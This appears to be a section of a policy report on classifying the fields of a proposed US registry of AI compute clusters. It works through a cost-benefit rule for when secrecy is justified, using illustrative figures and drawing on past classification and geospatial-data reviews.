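| The "secret" is still available elsewhere | Afghan force targets; the 50 missile-test recommendations | Commerce classifies an address that is on a county building permit |

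The timing of these decisions is harder to interpret. The Pentagon withheld the Afghan district figures when the Afghan government was losing ground, and it closed the missile-test schedule after years of delays, which suggests it may sometimes have been hiding bad news. But we would also expect an honest commander to withhold more when his army is losing, because it is then more vulnerable to an enemy who learns its weaknesses.

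## A worked decision for each kind of record

A government would be less likely to overclassify a compute registry if it decided how to protect each field before the first company reported. It could test each field with a short calculation.

Suppose an American registry covers 15 companies and 40 clusters. It records nine fields for each cluster, or 360 entries in all: operator, site, capacity, power and water use, chip type and count, serial numbers, network layout, physical security and customers. All counts, probabilities and dollar amounts in this example are illustrative.

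### Weighing secrecy against its costs

Executive Order 13526 allows but does not require officials to classify information that meets its four conditions, so they can first weigh the drawbacks of classifying it.

The closest official model comes from mapping. By the early 2000s some American organisations were withholding maps and location data without assessing the risk. The Federal Geographic Data Committee's *Guidelines for Providing Appropriate Access to Geospatial Data* (2005) said they should restrict data only if it would help someone choose a target or plan an attack, is hard to observe and missing from open sources, and would do more harm to security than good to society if released. The committee considered security measures, engineering plans and known weaknesses sensitive, but not a facility's existence or general layout. The National Academies' *Geospatial Data Governance Policies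 and Procedures* (2025) still offers this procedure as a model for airports.

Very little map data would have met even the first two tests. RAND's *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* examined 629 federal datasets that seemed especially likely to describe critical sites. Fewer than 6 per cent looked useful to an attacker, and fewer than 1 per cent looked both useful and unique. A compute registry would probably contain a larger share of sensitive data, because companies would report some facts they had never published.

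Specialists have proposed a similar comparison for classified information. Arvin Quist, a classification specialist, wrote in *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits* that officials generally weighed the drawbacks of secrecy, although the executive order then in force did not require it. The National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) recommended classifying information only if the damage from release "clearly outweighs" both the public interest in disclosure and the cost of secrecy. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *New "Balancing Test" Proposed for Use in Classifying Information* (2008), former ISOO director J. William Leonard suggested a narrower comparison between how much disclosing information would damage national security and how much withholding it would. If a customs officer could not find smuggled chips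 because the record was secret, that would count as damage from withholding.

### The decision rule

Officials should classify a field if the damage they expect to prevent each year is greater than the yearly cost of classifying it. In symbols, they should classify if:

Δp × D × u > O + R + S

- Δp is the fall in the yearly chance of disclosure when officials classify the field instead of keeping it confidential by statute.
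- D is the damage to national security, in dollars, if an adversary obtained the field for all 40 clusters and had no other source.
- u is the share of that damage that depends on information not already available elsewhere, which builds the added-harm rule into the calculation.
- O is the yearly cost to oversight, such as checks that auditors and legislators can no longer make.
- R is the yearly cost to reporting, including clearances for company staff and mistakes that nobody corrects.
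- S is the yearly cost to sharing with allies, state officials and other agencies.

Classification has all three drawbacks in addition to those of statutory confidentiality. If officials compared classification only with publication, they would credit it with protection that statutory confidentiality already provides with fewer drawbacks.

D should cover only damage to national defence or foreign relations. Quist cites *Cole v. Young*, a Supreme Court decision that distinguished the nation's safety from its general welfare. A cloud company's lost sales may justify confidentiality, but they do not belong in D.

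The rule also does not apply to figures a foreign government supplies in confidence, because officials would have to follow the terms on which they accepted them.

Suppose the yearly chance of disclosure is 6 per cent for a confidential file and 2 per cent for a classified one, so Δp is 0.04. The Commerce Department has had three known break-ins in about 20 years, which is a rate of 15 per cent a year, but not every intruder would have reached this file, so 6 per cent is at least plausible. The 2 per cent is closer to a guess, since nobody knows how many spies inside classified systems have gone unnoticed.

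### Three fields calculated

The site address is the easiest case. An adversary that knew none of the 40 addresses might do $200 million of damage with the full list. But 38 of the sites already appear in permits, news stories or satellite databases, so u is 2 ÷ 40, or 0.05. This assumes every site is equally valuable, which overstates the benefit of secrecy if the other two are small.

0.04 × $200 million × 0.05 = $0.4 million a year

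Classifying the addresses would cost $0.6 million in oversight, $0.2 million in reporting and $1 million in sharing, mostly because state grid planners lack clearances. The total is $1.8 million, more than four times the benefit, so officials should not classify the addresses.

The decision is much closer for serial numbers. Suppose smugglers with the full list could do $150 million of damage, and outsiders know almost none of the numbers, so u is 0.95.

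0.04 × $150 million × 0.95 = $5.7 million a year

Classifying the field would cost $0.5 million in oversight. It would cost another $1.5 million in reporting, because the engineers who match serial numbers to racks could not read the government's copy, and $4 million in sharing, because searches abroad would be delayed. The total is $6 million, so the field narrowly fails the test.

Physical security records cover guards, alarms, locks and known gaps. Suppose a thief or saboteur who had these details for every site would have a one-in-five chance of causing a $5 billion loss, which makes D $1 billion. Anyone can see the fences, and a determined spy might steal the details directly from an operator, so u is 0.8.

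0.04 × $1 billion × 0.8 = $32 million a year

The costs are $2 million for oversight, $4 million for reporting and $1 million for sharing, or $7 million altogether. Officials should classify this field.

### Which results change

The table varies the inputs. Each cell gives the yearly benefit against the yearly cost, in millions of dollars, and whether officials should classify.

| Change | Site address | Serial numbers | Physical security |
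|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 against 1.8: no | 5.7 against 6.0: no | 32 against 7: yes |
| Δp doubles to 0.08 | 0.8 against 1.8: no | 11.4 against 6.0: yes | 64 against 7: yes |
| Commerce isolates the confidential file, so Δp falls to 0.01 | 0.1 against 1.8: no | 1.4 against 6.0: no | 8 against 7: yes |
| Outsiders have missed ten sites instead of two | 2.0 against 1.8: yes | No change | No change |
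| The guide leaves the serial numbers of missing consignments unclassified, saving $3 million in sharing | No change | 5.7 against 3.0: yes | No change |

The left side of the rule multiplies D, u and Δp, so doubling any one of them would have the same effect. The result for addresses would not change. It would change only if outsiders have missed many more sites. Officials could check this by asking uncleared analysts to fill in a blank copy of the registry.

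The serial-number result changes twice, so officials cannot be confident in it. Under the executive order's doubt rule, they should leave the field unclassified. The isolated computer would still give them much of the protection that classification would provide.

The physical security field passes every test, but only narrowly if Commerce isolates its confidential file. If Commerce did that and D were half as large, the drawbacks of classification would outweigh the benefits. The case for classifying even the most dangerous field therefore depends partly on how poorly the government protects its unclassified systems.

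The second comparison is between confidentiality and publication. Publishing an address makes disclosure certain, so confidentiality lowers the chance of disclosure from 1 to 0.06. Keeping all 40 addresses confidential would prevent 0.94 × $200 million × 0.05, or $9.4 million, of expected damage in the first year. All of that damage comes from the two sites nobody has noticed, so the government could keep those two addresses confidential and publish the other 38 at almost no risk. Congress would have to allow the publication in the registry's own law, since section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act would normally forbid it.

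### What the calculation leaves out

Some losses from secrecy have no market price. An official can estimate what a month's delay in Singapore costs, but any dollar figure for a voter's ability to judge the government's AI policy would be close to arbitrary. The people who benefit from open records are also scattered, so an official who asks only colleagues will miss them. The Federal Geographic Data Committee pointed out that outside users can gain more from data than the organisation that produced it. It also warned that security advisers tend to overestimate risk and to overlook other sources of the same information.

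D could also be hundreds of times larger than the illustrative figure if there is a small chance that a stolen model would help someone kill thousands of people, and nobody can estimate that chance well. Officials should record such concerns in words beside the calculation. If they instead adjust D until it gives the answer they wanted, a reviewer will not be able to tell what persuaded them.

The rule also tests fields one at a time, although some are more dangerous together. A rota showing when one gate is unguarded is more useful to an attacker who also knows which network cabinet is behind it. Nine fields can combine in 502 ways, far too many to test. But if the government publishes only three fields, officials have just four combinations to check, plus whatever those fields reveal alongside outside data. Officials should repeat the test on any edited or combined version before releasing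 it.

### The result for all nine fields

The table applies the same reasoning to the other six fields, without dollar figures. The markings cover only the government's copy, so a company could still publish its own capacity.

| Field | Protection | Reason | Who may see it | Expiry | What the government publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | None | Permits and announcements usually give the name | Anyone | Not needed | The name |
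| Site | None for 38 sites; statutory confidentiality for two | Hiding a known address protects almost nothing | Anyone; for the two, officials, auditors and the operator | When the site becomes publicly known | 38 addresses and the number of unlisted sites |
| Power and water use | As for the site | Neighbours need the figures, which give only a rough idea of capacity | As for the site | As for the site | Yearly figures for listed sites |
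| Capacity | Statutory confidentiality | An exact figure is commercially sensitive and helps a rival state slightly | Officials, auditors and the operator; approved researchers in a reading room | Three years after the report | A rounded national total |
| Chip type and count | Statutory confidentiality | Anyone with the chip type and count could calculate capacity | As for capacity | Three years after the report | National totals by chip type |
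| Serial numbers | Statutory confidentiality, on an isolated computer | The calculation is too close to justify classification | Export-control officers, auditors and the operator; foreign customs for a missing consignment | When the operator scraps the chip | The number of chips missing |
| Network layout | Secret | It shows an intruder the way in, and outsiders cannot see it | Cleared officials and auditors; cleared staff of the operator | When the operator replaces the layout, or after five years | The share of sites that meet a security standard |
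| Physical security | Secret | The expected damage is well above the cost | As for network layout | When the operator replaces the measures, or after five years | The share of sites that meet a security standard |
| Customers | Statutory confidentiality; a classified annex for intelligence and military customers | Most deals are only commercially sensitive | Officials, auditors and the operator; cleared officials for the annex | Three years after the contract ends; ten years for the annex | The share of capacity that each industry rents |

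Only 80 of the 360 entries are Secret, plus a few lines in the customer annex. Intelligence agencies would probably want to read them. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a presidential memo in June directed agencies to guard leading models and their data centres from foreign adversaries.

None of these fields needs more than ten years of secrecy, so a guide for this registry should not exempt any of them from automatic declassification. Agencies can sometimes write such exemptions into their guides, and ISOO (2025) issued a notice on how to do it properly.

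### Writing and applying the guide

The classification guide would set a level, a reason and an expiry date for each of the two Secret rows and the customer annex. It should also list the fields that staff must not classify. The National Research Council wanted the Energy Department to publish its reasons for keeping each subject classified, including how it had weighed costs and benefits. Commerce could do the same without revealing any details of locks or cables.

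Guides often have basic flaws. Of the nine that the Information Security Oversight Office examined in 2024, two lacked a signature or the proper authority, and one did not give proper expiry dates. An auditor could start with those checks, then ask five analysts to mark the same invented report. If three classified the chip count and two did not, the guide or the training would need to be improved. Inspectors also found that four of five agencies could not prove that everyone with authority to classify had taken the required yearly refresher course.

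Staff must then mark each field separately. When they are busy, they are likely to put one label on the whole page instead, because it is quicker. Labels also spread through routine correspondence. One agency reported creating hundreds of classified documents, and inspectors found that most were e-mail replies or forwarded copies. In the compute registry, an auditor would look for reports with the same marking on all nine fields, and for Secret e-mails that are only about electricity bills.

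### The copy that other people can use

To avoid delays, analysts should write the releasable version of a warning at the same time as the secret one. *Australia's classification system must balance secrecy and usability*, a commentary in The Strategist, calls for "sanitisation by default", which means preparing versions for different users from the outset.

The releasable version of a warning can be issued promptly and still be too vague to act on. For example, the secret version might tell an operator to replace a certain model of door controller because intruders know how to open it, while the releasable one advises the operator to "review access arrangements". An auditor who compared only the dates would miss the problem. A better check would be to give the releasable version to a site engineer and ask what they would do next.

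Published totals need a different check. If Commerce published power use for 38 sites and an exact total for all 40, subtraction would reveal the combined power use of the two unlisted sites. Commerce would have to round the total enough to hide that figure. An auditor should try this subtraction, check whether one company makes up most of any figure, and compare this year's definitions with last year's. A total that falls by a fifth because officials stopped counting older chips would mislead readers even though every entry was correct.

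### Outside checks and challenges

Congressional committees and GAO should have access to the complete registry, including the Secret fields, under a written agreement that sets deadlines and funds a few cleared staff on each committee. Commerce could technically comply while taking months over each request, so an auditor would check the request log for answers that arrived too late for a hearing or a vote.

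If Commerce stalled, legislators could ask the companies directly, but this has become less reliable. The White House's November order on contractors also covers subcontractors, and companies that disobey could be banned from future federal contracts, according to *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* (Higham, 2026). The president signed the order a few weeks before Democrats were due to take control of both chambers. Most of the largest cloud companies sell to the government, so the agreement with Commerce would need to work without the companies' help.

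Officials and companies also need a way to challenge a marking. In 2024 the government-wide appeals panel decided only one challenge from an authorised holder, at the NSA. It upheld the classification but told the agency to mark the material in finer detail. Other holders may have disagreed with markings but settled the dispute inside their agencies or thought it unwise to complain. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, Lauren Harper proposes paying awards to staff who successfully challenge a marking in good faith.

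Companies without cleared staff should also be able to challenge their own entries. Auditors could test the process by adding a training record that is obviously classified too highly and seeing whether anyone objects. If nobody did within six months, a year without complaints would suggest that people were not challenging records they should.

### The yearly review

Reviewers should repeat the calculation every year with new inputs, because new satellite images may lower u and a break-in may raise Δp. They should also publish a few measures, chosen in advance:

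- How often two reviewers, working separately, mark the same sample of entries in the same way.
- How many days a partner or a congressional committee typically waits for a record.
- How many mistakes companies found in their own entries.
- How many people can open the Secret fields.
- How many fields or entries moved to weaker or stronger protection.

The government has no such figures for classification as a whole. Harper notes that the last government-wide count was for 2017, when officials made 58,501 new classification decisions and about 49 million decisions based on existing ones. ISOO later stopped publishing the count because agencies' figures were too inconsistent.

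A review can easily become a formality. Auditors should be suspicious if the stated reasons are identical three years in a row, or if reviewers raise protection several times and never lower it. They should also look for the warning signs seen in Afghanistan and in weapons testing. The National Research Council recommended an outside advisory board for the Energy Department, with security-cleared members who could make public, non-binding recommendations. A similar board could repeat the calculation with its own inputs and publicly explain where it disagreed.

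### Whether one complete file would be safer

A split record is harder to manage than a single Secret file, for which Commerce would need only one network, one list of readers and one rule that everyone could remember. If the record is split, an analyst might paste a line about alarms into the confidential file or e-mail it to a company. This will happen eventually, and each extra copy gives hackers another target.

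The best reply is that a smaller secret is easier to guard. The National Research Council recommended "high fences around narrow areas", meaning very strict security for a few well-defined subjects and little or none for the rest. If the whole registry were Secret, export-control officers and grid planners would need access to a network that also held the alarm plans. With a split record, perhaps 20 people could read those plans instead of 300. But this works only if Commerce limits who can read the plans. If it gave all 300 people access to both parts, splitting the record would add work for little benefit.

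Commerce should collect the ordinary fields on an unclassified system and join them to the Secret ones on a classified network, where analysts can still have a complete file. Copying unclassified entries onto that network is fairly easy, and the originals stay unclassified. Moving information the other way is slow because someone must check that nothing secret goes with it.

A harder objection is that published fields help outsiders work out the protected ones. An H100 draws about 1.25 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power. If Commerce published that a site's computers draw 100 megawatts and that its chips are H100s, anyone could estimate that it held about 80,000 of them. The table therefore gives chip types only as national totals. Publishing power use still reveals part of the capacity field, but it adds little for large sites, whose power use outsiders can already estimate.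 Publishing yearly instead of daily figures also avoids showing when a company started a training run.

If the customer field in the published record were blank only for sites with intelligence customers, the blank would identify those sites. Commerce could enter "undisclosed" for those customers in the confidential file and let any commercial customer choose the same label. Nobody would have to enter false information, which the Federal Geographic Data Committee told mapping agencies never to do.

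The two unlisted sites are harder to disguise. A foreign service that reads "38 of 40" learns that two are missing and may search more intensively. Commerce could leave out the number, but outside researchers would then have more trouble checking for unreported sites. In this example, publishing the number seems worth the risk because a capable foreign service would be looking for unlisted sites anyway.
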